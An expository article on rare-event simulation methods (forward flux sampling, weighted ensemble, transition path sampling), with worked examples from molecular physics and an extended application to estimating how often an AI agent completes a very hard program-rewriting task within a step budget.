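# Forward Flux Sampling, Weighted Ensemble and Transition Path Sampling, and Their Use for Estimating Rare Task Completion by AI Agents

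## Rare transitions and the cost of direct simulation

Forward flux sampling, weighted ensemble and transition path sampling are computer methods for studying rare transitions. These are changes that a randomly moving system makes so rarely that an ordinary simulation will probably end before one happens. Physicists and chemists developed the methods, mostly for molecules. Forward flux sampling stores runs at a series of thresholds on the way to the target and restarts them from there. Weighted ensemble simulates many runs in parallel, copying those in rarely visited regions and thinning out the rest. Transition path sampling takes one successful run and alters it to make others. All three can estimate how often the transition happens and produce a collection of runs showing how it happens.

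*Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (Allen, Valeriani and ten Wolde, 2009) lists earthquakes, financial crashes and telecommunications network failures as rare events, alongside chemical reactions and the freezing of liquids. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task step by step using software tools, presents a similar problem when it attempts something almost beyond its ability. It starts from a known point, part of what follows is random, and it may succeed only once in a hundred thousand attempts.

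### States, runs and regions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To simulate the folding, a computer stores the position and velocity of every atom, which together make up the *state* of the system. At each time step, the program calculates the forces on the atoms, adds random pushes that represent collisions with the surrounding water, and computes a new state. The complete sequence of states, from start to end, is a *trajectory*, or *run*. *A gentle introduction to the non-equilibrium physics of trajectories* (Zuckerman and Russo, 2021) compares it to a movie.

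The unfolded shapes make up the *start region A*, and the folded shapes make up the *target region B*. Each is a region rather than a single state because a chain can be unfolded in countless ways, and even a folded protein keeps changing shape slightly.

Suppose the agent must rewrite a large program in another programming language so that the new version passes all 200 of the original program's tests, and it can take at most 1,000 steps. At each step the language model writes some text, often a command. The computer executes the command, and the output joins the *context*, the text from which the model produces its next step. The state consists of the context, the files and running programs, and the number of steps left. The process is random because the model draws each word from a probability distribution. A is the state when the evaluator hands over the task, B is every state in which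 all 200 tests pass, and a run is one attempt.

Both descriptions assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Such a process is called a Markov chain, and *Analysis and Optimization of Weighted Ensemble Sampling* (Aristoff, 2016) treats simulated molecules this way. An agent's run is also a Markov chain if the state includes everything that affects the next step. If a website changes between two visits, for example, the state has to include the website.

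A *snapshot* is a saved copy of an agent's context and environment from which the run can resume. An *arrival state* is a mid-task state that the agent reached by itself, such as a program it has half translated. If an engineer translates the first half instead and hands it to the agent, the result is a *prepared state*. Arrival and prepared states can differ a good deal even when they pass the same tests. The *path ensemble* is the probability distribution over successful runs, meaning those that go from A to B.

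### Measuring progress

A user needs a measure of how far a run has come to restart runs partway or copy the promising ones. This measure is called the *order parameter*, or the progress coordinate in papers on weighted ensemble. An *interface* is a threshold value of the order parameter. For a freezing liquid, in which a small crystal has to form first, Allen and colleagues give the usual order parameter as the number of particles in crystalline surroundings. For the agent, the number of passing tests is an obvious candidate. An agent's task may also have *milestones*, which are intermediate goals that an evaluator can check, such as "the program compiles".

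The user chooses the order parameter and may choose badly. Ideally, the user would know the *committor*, the probability that a run continued from a given state will reach B before it returns to A. An agent does not return to A, so for an agent the committor is the probability of reaching B before the run fails or the budget runs out.

One attempt at the rewriting task might pass 120 tests with a design that cannot support the other 80, while another passes only 40 with a sound design. The first attempt is well ahead on the order parameter, but its committor may be close to zero. The committor also depends on the budget, because the same files give a much lower chance of success with 20 steps left than with 500. At the start of the task, the committor is the probability that the whole attempt succeeds, which is what an evaluator wants to know.

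A *reaction coordinate* is a variable that determines the committor, so that any two states with the same value have the same chance of reaching B. Allen and colleagues describe the committor itself as in some sense the ideal reaction coordinate. But it is a complicated function of every coordinate of the system, so knowing it exactly would explain little until someone expressed it in a few meaningful quantities. Measuring it also takes a lot of computation, because the usual procedure is to start many runs from each state and count how many reach B.

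### A rate or a probability

Chemists usually want a *rate*, which is the expected number of transitions from A to B per unit of time spent in A. Evaluators of agents usually want to know how likely one run is to reach B within its budget of time or steps, which is the *completion probability*.

For many molecular transitions the first gives the second. Suppose the system spends a long time in A, jiggling about, and that when it does cross to B it crosses quickly. The chance of a transition in the next instant is then the same however much time has already passed, which is what *memoryless* means. If the rate is k, Allen and colleagues give the distribution of the waiting time T as k·e^(−kT). Adding this up from zero to T gives the probability of a transition within time T:

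P(T) = 1 − e^(−kT) = kT − (kT)²/2 + …

When kT is small, the probability of a transition within time T, 1 − exp(−kT), is approximately kT, so doubling the time roughly doubles the probability. At kT = 0.01, the error is about half a percent. The approximation fails for long times. At T = 1/k, it gives a probability of 1, but the true value is 63%.

Zuckerman and Russo estimate that the longest practical simulation of most biological molecules on 2021 hardware is 1 to 10 microseconds, while the processes of interest typically take milliseconds to seconds. If a protein takes one second on average to fold, so that k is one per second, a 10-microsecond run has about a 0.00001 chance of showing it fold, provided that the crossing itself takes much less than 10 microseconds.

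The agent meets none of these conditions. It does not linger in A, because its first step takes it to a new state. Its chance of finishing at any given step starts at zero, since no agent can rewrite a large program in five steps. That chance may then rise as the work comes together, or fall as the context fills with failed repairs. Doubling the budget from 1,000 steps to 2,000 could multiply the chance of success by five or hardly change it, so no single k describes how success depends on the budget. A completion probability is still meaningful if it is reported with its step budget.

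Engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the probability that a building's response to an earthquake will exceed a danger threshold at some point during a fixed interval (Beck and Zuev, 2015, *Rare Event Simulation*). The interval corresponds to the agent's budget.

An evaluator can still produce a rate by starting a new attempt whenever the last one ends. If the completion probability is 0.00001 and the mean attempt length is 800 steps, the agent succeeds on average once per 80 million steps. But this rate depends on the evaluator's choice to restart and doesn't measure progress within an attempt.

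### Detailed balance, and runs that never play backwards

A simulated protein left undisturbed at constant temperature eventually reaches equilibrium. It keeps folding and unfolding, but as Zuckerman and Russo explain, passages between any two small groups of states are equally frequent in both directions, apart from noise. This property is *detailed balance*. It also holds for whole trajectories, each of which occurs as often as its exact reverse, so one could not tell whether a recording of the simulation was playing forwards or backwards.

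Allen and colleagues call a system "equilibrium" if its rules of motion obey detailed balance, even if it has not yet settled, and "nonequilibrium" otherwise. One of their nonequilibrium examples is a genetic switch, a set of chemical reactions that flips a cell between two patterns of gene activity. Zuckerman and Russo instead apply the words to a collection of trajectories and the conditions under which it arises. In their usage, a simulation that puts every folded protein straight back into A is nonequilibrium because it produces a steady one-way flow, even though the molecule itself has not changed.

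Detailed balance, which holds for systems at equilibrium, provides two shortcuts. The Boltzmann distribution gives the relative frequency of every state without simulation. And because the motion is reversible, a simulator can start in the middle of a transition and run time backwards to see how the system could have got there. Transition path sampling in its common form relies on both. Forward flux sampling, which was designed for nonequilibrium systems, only runs forwards.

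An agent's run is clearly a nonequilibrium process. If the agent creates a file and deletes it two steps later, the folder is as it was, but the context now holds a record of both actions and the budget has shrunk. The agent never revisits an earlier state, so there are no reverse transitions. There is also no way to run a language model backwards from a finished program to a plausible history of how it was written.

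The evaluator of an agent knows how often each starting state occurs, because they wrote the instructions and set up the files. This removes one of the usual difficulties with nonequilibrium physical systems, where nobody knows these frequencies in advance.

### The error of direct simulation

The obvious way to estimate a completion probability p is *direct simulation*: run the system from the start n times and divide the number of successes by n. Its error follows in a few lines. Score each run 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average score is p. The average of the squared score is also p, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance of one run is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by the quantity under estimation:

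relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, the relative error is very nearly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of successes, so precision depends only on that number. A 10% error takes about a hundred successes whether p is one in ten thousand or one in a billion, but a smaller p means more failed runs. Beck and Zuev rearrange the formula to give the number of runs needed for a chosen error δ: n = 1/(pδ²). With p = 0.00001 and δ = 0.1, this gives 10 million runs.

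| Runs at p = 0.00001 | Expected successes | Relative error | Chance of no success at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 316% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 10% | practically zero |

If each attempt at the rewriting task took eight hours, 10 million attempts would take one agent about 9,000 years. An evaluator could spread the work over many machines, but the total cost would be the same. The number of attempts needed grows quickly with greater precision or a rarer event. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives an example in which estimating p = 0.000001 with an error of 1% takes 10 billion samples.

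The last column of the table matters most in practice, since few evaluators can carry out even 10,000 long runs. The most likely result is then an estimate of exactly zero. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) measures error relative to p, so by its standard an estimate of zero is substantially wrong however small p is. The formula above can't be used to detect this problem from the data, because users normally substitute their estimate for the unknown p, and an estimate of zero leads to division by zero.

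The accuracy of direct simulation does not depend on how many variables the state has or how oddly shaped the target region is, a strength that Beck and Zuev stress. The method needs only independent runs and a way to recognise success. These properties are very useful for agents, whose state is an unstructured collection of text and files. When p is one in twenty, there is little reason to use anything else.

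When p is small, the solution is to use partial progress. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 may consist of five stages, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before, which is easy to measure. Forward flux sampling and weighted ensemble both use this idea, and both descend from a scheme by Kahn and Harris (1951) for simulating particles passing through matter. In that scheme, which Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues quote in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, a particle that enters a more important region splits in two, and each copy carries half the weight and continues independently.

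## Forward flux sampling

Allen, Warren and ten Wolde introduced forward flux sampling in 2005 in *Sampling rare switching events in biochemical networks*, where they used it to calculate how often a genetic switch flips by chance. Transition path sampling already existed, but it requires knowing in advance how often each state occurs, which nobody knows for a network of chemical reactions in a living cell. Forward flux sampling resembles the splitting scheme of Kahn and Harris, but it was inspired most directly by transition interface sampling, a variant of transition path sampling. Allen and colleagues write in their 2009 review that they learned only later of similar methods for modelling telecommunications networks.

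The method saves time by reusing chance progress towards B. A run that by chance gets partway to B will usually fall back to A, and direct simulation then has to wait for it to make that progress again. *Computing stationary distributions in equilibrium and non-equilibrium systems with Forward Flux Sampling* (Valeriani, Allen and colleagues, 2007) explains that storing the state at each interface makes use of all such progress, because the program can restart from the stored state many times.

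### The algorithm, applied to a genetic toggle switch

The toggle switch consists of two genes that repress each other. Each gene makes a protein whose molecules join in pairs, and a pair turns the other gene off by attaching to the DNA. The cell therefore holds many copies of one protein and few of the other until a chance series of reactions reverses the balance. In the version described here, only one pair can attach to the DNA at a time. The unit of time is the average time an active gene takes to make one protein molecule.

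The order parameter is the number of copies of the second protein minus the number of copies of the first. A covers values up to −24, and B begins at 24. In *Simulating rare events in equilibrium or non-equilibrium stochastic systems*, Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde placed interfaces at −24, −22, −18, −15, −12, −9 and −4, and used the border of B as the last one.

1. Run the system in A. Each time it leaves A and reaches the first interface, count the crossing and store the state. The number of crossings divided by the elapsed time is the *flux*. Here it was 0.0122 per unit of time, so collecting 1,000 states took about 82,000 units.
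2. Pick one of the stored states at random and continue from it, with new random numbers, until the system either reaches the next interface or falls back into A. This is a *trial run*. If it reaches the next interface, store its final state there. Of 6,000 trial runs from the first interface, about 25% reached −22, which left about 1,500 new states.
3. Repeat step 2 from each interface in turn, always starting from the states that the previous stage stored. The fractions of successful trials in the seven stages were 0.25, 0.20, 0.30, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.34.
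4. Multiply the flux by all the fractions to get the rate.

If Φ is the flux and P(j+1 | j) is the probability that a run from A that has reached interface j goes on to interface j+1 before it returns to A, the formula is

rate = Φ × P(1 | 0) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(n | n−1)

where interface n is the border of B. For the toggle switch, the product of the probabilities was 0.000078, and the rate was 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ flips per unit of time, give or take 0.2 × 10⁻⁷. Direct simulation gave the same figure, but it took 9 billion units of simulated time, in which the switch flipped 8,808 times.

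A trial may drop below several interfaces and climb back, and it fails only if it re-enters A. If the system flips into B during step 1, the program puts it back in A and lets it settle before continuing.

In the 2005 calculations, which used different interfaces and more trials, Allen and colleagues found that direct simulation of this switch took 40 to 90 times as much computer time as forward flux sampling. For a switch that flips about 50 times more often, direct simulation took only three to six times as much. This is expected, because direct simulation takes more computer time as the event gets rarer, while forward flux sampling took about the same amount for both switches.

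They then slowed the breakdown of the proteins, which made the switch more stable. Its estimated flip rate was 1.92 × 10⁻⁹, about 500 times lower, so observing as many flips directly would take about 500 times as long. No direct simulation confirms this rate. The evidence for it is that forward flux sampling agreed with direct simulation on the two faster switches.

### Why forward simulation is enough

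The formula contains only a count of crossings and a series of success fractions. Both come from running the system forwards from states it reached by itself, so the user doesn't need to know how common those states are in general. Each trial also begins where an earlier one ended, so the successful pieces join into a complete run from A to B that follows the system's own rules, with no artificial force. The calculation doesn't depend on detailed balance, which the toggle switch violates because its proteins form and break down in irreversible reactions.

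The formula holds even when the states stored at an interface differ greatly from one another. Allen and colleagues stress that it does not require the system to forget its history between interfaces. P(j+1 | j) is an average over states, weighted by how often runs from A arrive at them, so the stored states must be ones that such runs reached. If an engineer supplied a prepared state instead, the fraction of successful trials would estimate the probability of reaching the next interface from that state, which may be quite different from the average.

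Forward flux sampling requires randomness. If the dynamics were deterministic, every trial from a given state would be identical, so repeating it would add no information. Ordinary simulations of molecules are deterministic, but Allen and colleagues, in their 2009 review, describe adding a weak random disturbance that imitates contact with a heat source. They consider this harmless because tiny differences between two such simulations grow large within a few picoseconds anyway. Restarting an AI agent would likewise be pointless if its language model always chose the most probable word and the environment always responded in the same way.

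Forward flux sampling doesn't need the run in A when it is applied to an agent. Every attempt leaves the start exactly once, so there is no flux to measure, and the first factor is the probability that an attempt reaches the first interface. The product of the factors is the completion probability. A trial fails when the agent gives up or runs out of steps. The method has already been used for transitions that go in only one direction. In the same paper as the seven-stage calculation, Allen and colleagues simulated a motor pulling a chain molecule through a pore. The chain never comes back, and the program returns it to its starting position after each passage.

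### How large the error is

Suppose that M trials start from an interface and that each has the same probability P of reaching the next one. The estimated fraction has variance P(1 − P)/M, by the same reasoning as for direct simulation. Dividing by P² gives the relative variance, (1 − P)/(MP). When several independent estimates with small errors are multiplied together, their relative variances add up, so for the whole product

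relative variance ≈ sum over all interfaces of (1 − P)/(MP)

Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde derive this result in *Forward Flux Sampling-type schemes for simulating rare events*. They leave out the error in the flux, which takes little computation to measure accurately.

The event with a probability of 0.00001 consists of five stages, each with P = 0.1. With 200 trials per stage, each stage contributes 0.9/(200 × 0.1) = 0.045 to the squared relative error. The sum is 0.225, so the relative error is about 47%. Direct simulation would need about 440,000 runs to do as well. Forward flux sampling uses 1,000 trials, none longer than a complete run. For eight-hour attempts at the rewriting task, that is at most 11 months of computing on one machine, compared with 400 years for direct simulation.

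An error of 47% is large, but it is small enough to distinguish a probability of one in 100,000 from one in 1,000. Reducing it to 10% takes 4,500 trials per stage, or 22,500 in all, compared with 10 million direct runs. The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, there are ten such stages, and 2,000 trials in all give an error of 67%. Direct simulation would need about 22 billion runs for the same precision.

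These figures assume that luck at one interface doesn't affect the chances at the next, but in a real calculation it often does. With 200 trials and P = 0.1, only about 20 states reach the next interface, and everything that follows starts from them. If those 20 happen to be unusually likely to progress, the later fractions will all be too high.

The simple formula also assumes that every state at an interface is equally likely to succeed. Allen and colleagues correct for this by adding a term for each interface, which they call the landscape variance. This term is approximately U/(P²N), where U is the variance of the success probability among the states at the interface and N is the number of states stored there.

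Suppose that half the stored states in the five-stage example have a 20% chance of reaching the next interface and the other half have none. The average is still 0.1, but U is 0.01, and each of the four interfaces with about 20 stored states adds roughly 0.05 to the relative variance. The error rises from 47% to 65%. Reducing this extra error would require storing more states rather than running more trials from the same 20.

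The formulas closely matched the measured variance and amount of computation for a particle moving at random in a two-dimensional force field, but their predictions were off by a factor of about 10 for the toggle switch and the chain molecule. For one pass through the seven-stage toggle switch calculation, the simple formula gives an error of 6.6%. If the true variance were ten times larger, the error would be 21%. It is safer to repeat the entire calculation several times and measure how much the answers vary, although this multiplies the amount of computation.

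### Branched growth and the Rosenbluth method

Forward flux sampling moves a collection of states from one interface to the next, so it must store many states at once. Allen, Frenkel and ten Wolde devised two variants that build one path at a time, both modelled on techniques for simulating polymer chains.

In *branched growth*, the program starts a fixed number of trials from a single state at the first interface. Each trial that reaches the next interface becomes the starting point for a fixed number of new trials, and so on, producing a tree of paths. The estimate from one tree is the number of branches that reach B divided by the number that would have reached it if every trial had succeeded. The final estimate is the average over many trees, counting those that died out as zero.

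The difficulty is choosing the number of trials per state. With P = 0.1, ten trials produce one success on average, so the expected number of branches stays constant and a five-stage tree takes about 50 trials. Twenty such trees use 1,000 trials and, by the formulas of Allen and colleagues, give the same 47% error as forward flux sampling. With 20 trials per state, the number of branches doubles at each stage on average, and one tree takes about 620 trials. With five, most trees (59%) end at the first stage. Either choice requires about 2.4 times as many trials for the same error, ignoring differences in trial length. A user who doesn't yet know P can easily choose too many or too few.

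The *Rosenbluth method* also starts several trials from one state, but it picks one of the successful ones at random and continues only from there. This saves storage and produces unbranched paths that are easy to analyse. However, it underrepresents paths on which many trials succeeded, so the program weights each path by the product of its numbers of successes at each interface. A path with three successes at each of two interfaces gets nine times the weight of a path with one success at each.

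In the original version, the program applies these weights by accepting or rejecting each new estimate at random and reuses the previous estimate after a rejection. If it accepts half of them, the variance at that interface triples. In their review, Allen and colleagues prefer to calculate a weighted average directly, which is simpler to program. The first paper also tested waste recycling, another way to apply the weights.

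For the toggle switch, Allen and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Rate (× 10⁻⁷) | Simulation steps (× 10¹¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | 9.4 ± 0.2 | 14.8 |
| Forward flux sampling | 9.4 ± 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Branched growth | 9.3 ± 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rosenbluth, accept or reject | 9.4 ± 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Rosenbluth, waste recycling | 9.4 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |

Branched growth looks best here, but they warn against ranking the variants by this table because they had not tuned the interfaces or the numbers of trials. In their later analysis, they favour ordinary forward flux sampling for calculating rates because it works well over a wide range of settings.

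In all three versions, much of the computation goes to trials that fail. A trial that starts close to B and fails has to go all the way back to A before the program can stop it. *Pruning* shortens some of these trials. When a trial falls back to the previous interface, the program stops it with a fixed probability, say three in four, and gives each survivor four times the weight to compensate. Pruning kept the results for the toggle switch and the chain molecule correct but did not make the calculations more efficient.

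### Placing the interfaces

If interfaces are too far apart, almost no trial reaches the next one, which is the original problem again. If they are too close together, successive stages measure nearly the same thing. Kratzer, Arnold and Allen (2013), in *Automatic, optimized interface placement in forward flux sampling simulations*, start from Borrero and Escobedo's rule that, for a fixed number of interfaces, the expected number of successful trials should be the same at each. If every stage has the same number of trials, every stage should also have the same P. An evaluator of the rewriting task might therefore need few interfaces over the first 100 passing tests and many over the last 20.

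Kratzer and colleagues then calculated which P is best when the number of interfaces is free. Efficiency falls sharply when P is below about 0.2 and is generally high above about 0.3, until the interfaces become so close that successive stages are no longer independent. The peak is broad, so P does not need precise tuning. The five-stage example uses P = 0.1, which is below the efficient range, but this adds little error. Ten stages with P ≈ 0.32 and 100 trials each also use 1,000 trials, and the error formula again gives about 47%.

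The constant-flux rule requires the user to know the success probabilities before running the calculation that measures them. The user can start with poor interfaces and improve them after a first run, but if the event is very rare, that run may never finish. Kratzer and colleagues instead place each interface during the calculation. The program starts about 15 trial runs from the current interface and counts how many reach a provisional next one. It moves the provisional interface closer if too few arrive, or further away if too many do, and tries again.

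Jiang, Pu and Hou (2013), in *An Efficient Self-optimized Sampling Method for Rare Events in Nonequilibrium Systems*, use short runs to estimate how the chance of success falls with distance, then place the next interface where that chance reaches a chosen value. On a simple model with two stable states, their method took 5.7 seconds of computer time, compared with 75.6 seconds for evenly spaced interfaces. The method can also detect an intermediate state where runs get stuck, because the number of trials that neither reach the next interface nor return to A then jumps from zero. The program can treat this state as a new starting region.

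### Order parameters that jump

In the 2005 paper, Allen and colleagues require an order parameter that crosses at most one interface in a single simulation step. The toggle switch meets this condition easily because one reaction changes the numbers of molecules only slightly. Other order parameters can cross several interfaces in one step. For example, if the interfaces for the rewriting task are at 50 and 100 passing tests, an agent with 40 passing tests might repair a fault that affects most of the program and go to 150 in one step, crossing both interfaces.

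The program stores this state at the 50-test interface, and the next stage starts trials from it. The count is already above 100, so if the program checks only for a rise from below 100 to above it, it will not detect a crossing unless the agent first breaks something. The program may therefore record trials from the most successful runs as failures, which makes the estimated probability too low.

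One remedy is to check the order parameter before the first step of each trial. If the state is already past the next interface, the trial counts as a success and the same state goes into the next collection. The product formula stays correct because P(2 | 1) is the probability that a run that has reached interface 1 also reaches interface 2, and this run has reached both. However, the next collection may contain many identical copies of one state.

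Another remedy is to wait until the current collection is complete and then place the next interface beyond its most advanced state. This avoids the copies, but one unusually large jump could put the next interface so far away that hardly any other trial reaches it. Haji-Akbari's *Forward-flux sampling with jumpy order parameters* (2018) is devoted to this problem.

### Conditions that change with time

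The rate formula is valid only if the rate is constant. If a liquid heats up during the simulation, states stored early and late are subject to different conditions, and no single rate describes the transition. *Non-Stationary Forward Flux Sampling* (Becker, Allen and ten Wolde, 2012) presents a version of the method for such systems.

A limit on the agent's steps creates a similar difficulty, since the chance of success depends on how many steps are left. The ordinary product formula still gives the completion probability if each snapshot records how many steps the agent has used and each trial continues the count from there. Each factor is then the probability of reaching the next interface before the budget runs out. The difference between early and late arrivals adds to the landscape variance, which makes the estimate less precise but not biased. Resetting the step counter at each restart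 would be a mistake, because in a five-stage calculation with a budget of 1,000 steps, the evaluator would be estimating the chance of success for an agent that can take up to 5,000.

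## Weighted ensemble

Weighted ensemble also copies the runs that happen to get ahead, but at fixed times instead of at interfaces. Huber and Kim devised it in 1996 to simulate how small molecules drifting through water bind to a protein. Most of the molecules drift away without binding. The method keeps some of them near the protein and still gives the correct binding rate, because it tracks how much probability each run represents.

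Each run, or *walker*, has a *weight*, and the weights add up to one. In direct simulation with 100 runs, each walker keeps a weight of 1/100 throughout. In weighted ensemble, copying a walker divides its weight among the copies, and removing a walker passes its weight to other walkers.

### One round by hand

1. Start several walkers in A with equal weights.
2. Run every walker forwards for a fixed interval of ordinary simulation. The weights stay the same.
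3. Sort the walkers into *bins* by their order parameter.
4. Bring every occupied bin to its target number of walkers. If it has too few, *split* some of them into copies. If it has too many, *merge* some. The total weight in each bin stays the same.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the time runs out, then add up the weights of the walkers that arrived in B.

Suppose an evaluator starts four attempts at the rewriting task, each with a weight of 1/4, and pauses them after 100 steps. Three of the programs pass fewer than 50 tests and one passes more, so three walkers are in the low bin and one is in the high bin. The evaluator wants two walkers in each bin.

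The high bin has one walker too few, so the evaluator copies its snapshot and gives each copy half the weight, 1/8. The low bin has one too many, so the evaluator removes one and splits the bin's total weight of 3/4 equally between the other two, giving each 3/8. The weights still add up to one. Four attempts are still running, so compute use has not changed, but half of them now continue from the more advanced program instead of a quarter.

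The program chooses at random which of the low walkers survive. *An Ergodic Theorem for the Weighted Ensemble Method* (Aristoff, 2019) analyses a version that draws from the bin once for each walker needed, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Each low walker here has a one-in-three chance at each draw, and the same one may fill both places. *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* (Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman, 2008) follows Huber and Kim and merges walkers in pairs. Two low walkers, with equal chances of surviving, become one with a weight of 1/2, and the third keeps its 1/4. Both versions are correct. Drawing with replacement gives simpler formulas, but Aristoff notes that residual sampling, which is less random, performs much better.

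The two copies in the high bin soon diverge, and if one has reached a still higher bin by step 200, it can split again. A walker that has split in two ten times has about a thousandth of its original weight, so a modest number of walkers can represent a very small probability. By contrast, the smallest nonzero estimate from four direct runs is 1/4.

### Why any bins give the right average

For the proof, let w be a walker's weight and q its committor for the time it has left. Let S be the sum of w × q over all walkers, which is the probability of success that the current collection represents.

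- At the start, the committor averages p, the probability under study, and the weights add up to one, so S averages p.
- Ordinary simulation leaves S unchanged on average. A committor is already an average over everything that could happen next, so if a state has a 10% chance of success, the states that follow it also have a 10% chance on average.
- Resampling (the splitting and merging) leaves S unchanged on average. In a bin with total weight W and a target of n walkers, each draw picks a given walker with probability w/W, and each copy gets a weight of W/n. The expected weight that goes to its copies is n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w.

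At the end, q is 1 for every walker that has reached B and 0 for the others, so S is the total weight in B, which is the estimate. The estimate therefore equals p on average, for any number of walkers. W and n cancel in the third step, so the bins and targets do not affect the average.

In the worked example, suppose the three low walkers have committors of 0, 0 and 0.04, and the high walker has 0.2. Before resampling, S is (0.04 + 0.2)/4 = 0.06, with 0.01 from the low bin and 0.05 from the high walker. Splitting the high walker leaves its contribution at 0.05. The two draws from the low bin pick the walker with committor 0.04 zero times, once or twice, with probabilities 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, so the low bin contributes 0, 0.015 or 0.03. The average is still 0.01.

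*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to text generation and gives this proof, which requires two conditions. Every occupied bin must keep at least one walker, because otherwise the bin's weight would be lost. The choice of bins and targets may depend only on what has happened so far.

Zhang and colleagues reach the same result by a more general argument. They treat each walker's entire history as one item in a sample, and resampling replaces that sample with another that represents the same distribution of histories. The argument therefore also covers processes whose next step depends on more than the present state. One of their tests used a walk on a grid that tends to move to the squares it has visited least often, so each step depends on the whole path so far. Weighted ensemble gave an estimate of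 10.865% (± 0.015 percentage points) for the share of walks that reach the right-hand wall before the left-hand one, and direct simulation gave 10.854%.

Changing the number of bins at random before every resampling, in an attempt to break the method, also left the distribution of crossing times unchanged. In another test, the program built its bins around configurations chosen from the current walkers to be as far apart as possible. It found B by both available routes without any information about where B was. This may matter for agent tasks where nobody can say in advance what good partial progress looks like.

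An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the whole calculation. A single calculation can still give zero or a number far too large, and the choice of bins strongly affects how often that happens.

### A probability within a fixed time

The simpler of weighted ensemble's two uses is to estimate the probability of reaching B by a given time. A walker that reaches B early stops and keeps its weight until the end. For the rewriting task, with a budget of 1,000 steps and resampling every 100 steps, the evaluator resamples nine times, then estimates the completion probability by adding up the weights of the attempts that passed all 200 tests. At each resampling, all unfinished walkers have used the same number of steps, so comparing them is fair.

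Liu and colleagues prove that the same walkers also give an unbiased estimate for any other definition of success at the end of the run. An evaluator who later wants the probability of passing at least 150 tests can add up the final weights of the walkers that did so, without running the agent again. That estimate may be less precise if the bins suited the original target better.

### A rate from a steady flow

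To estimate a rate, users return each walker to A as soon as it arrives in B, with its weight intact. After a while the distribution of weight settles into a steady state, in which a constant amount arrives in B per unit of time. The *Hill relation* says that this steady flux J is the rate, or equivalently that

mean time to go from A to B = 1/J

The reason is clear from a single system that is put back in A each time it reaches B. If a passage takes m seconds on average, the system arrives about t/m times in a long time t, or 1/m times per second. The weights describe where such a system is likely to be, so weight also arrives in B at 1/m per second. For a protein that takes one second to fold on average, the weight that arrives in each interval of 100 picoseconds is about 10⁻¹⁰. Direct simulation would need about ten billion such intervals to see one folding event on average, while weighted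 ensemble can produce walkers with weights that small.

The steady state takes time to develop. All the weight starts in A, often in a single structure, and the flux into B starts at zero and rises. Splitting does not speed this up because, by the unbiasedness result, the weights at any moment match, on average, the distribution that direct simulation would have at the same moment. Each walker must therefore run for as long as an ordinary simulation takes to reach steady state. Aristoff points out that this can take far less time than the transition itself, and the method saves the most computation when it does.

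It can also take a long time, for example when a protein has a half-folded form that fills and empties slowly. Suppose the flux approaches its final value exponentially, with a relaxation time r. The average flux over a run of length r is only 37% of the true rate, and over a run of length 10r it is 90%. Discarding the early part of the run removes most of this error, but the user has to know where that part ends, and a slow climb is hard to tell from a plateau when the flux is very noisy.

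Longer runs improve steady-state estimates. Aristoff proves that the time average of the weights converges to the true steady-state value, even with a fixed number of walkers, provided that the underlying process approaches its steady state at a uniform rate from every starting point. Unbiasedness alone would not guarantee this, because the variance of an unbiased method can become too large over long times.

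An evaluator who wants only an agent's completion probability can ignore the slow approach to a steady state.

### Where the error comes from

Luck enters a calculation in two places. During an interval, a walker may happen to do well or badly. At a resampling, the draw may happen to keep the more promising walkers in a bin or the less promising ones. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated probability is exactly the sum of the two contributions:

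variance = expected total of w² × U, over all walkers and intervals
  + expected total of W² × V / n, over all bins and resamplings

U is the variance of a walker's committor at the end of the interval, given its state at the beginning. V is the weighted variance of the committor among a bin's walkers just before resampling. Direct simulation has only the first term, and each of its N walkers keeps a weight of 1/N.

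Splitting reduces the first term because the weights are squared. A walker with a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.01 × U, while ten copies with a weight of 0.01 each contribute 0.001 × U in total. Merging adds to the second term, but V is zero if all the walkers in a bin have the same committor, because it then makes no difference which of them survive. The order parameter therefore only has to group states with similar committors, and doesn't have to equal the committor.

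For a large number of walkers N, the variance approaches σ²/N, where

σ² = sum of (π²/α) × U over all bins and intervals + sum of (π²/α) × V over all bins and resamplings

Here π is the probability that an ordinary run is in the bin at that time, α is the share of the walkers that the bin receives, and U and V are averages over ordinary runs. Direct simulation has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, so weighted ensemble needs fewer walkers by a factor of p(1 − p)/σ². If this factor is below one, weighted ensemble is worse than direct simulation. The formula assumes that the user fixes the bins in advance and that every bin keeps a definite share of the walkers as N grows. Liu and colleagues build some of their bins from the data during the run, so they treat the formula as an approximation for those bins.

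Suppose that each of the five stages of the event with a probability of 0.00001 takes a fifth of the budget, and that an attempt that misses a stage can no longer succeed. The evaluator resamples after each of the first four stages and uses two bins, one for attempts on schedule and one for failures. If nearly all the walkers go to the on-schedule bin, then by the formula each stage adds 9/N to the squared relative error, for a total of 45/N. With 200 walkers the error is 47%, the same as forward flux sampling gave with 200 trials per stage. The calculation uses at most as many steps as 200 complete attempts, which is 67 days on one machine if each attempt takes eight hours. If half the walkers go to the failures instead, the total is 81/N and the error rises to 64%.

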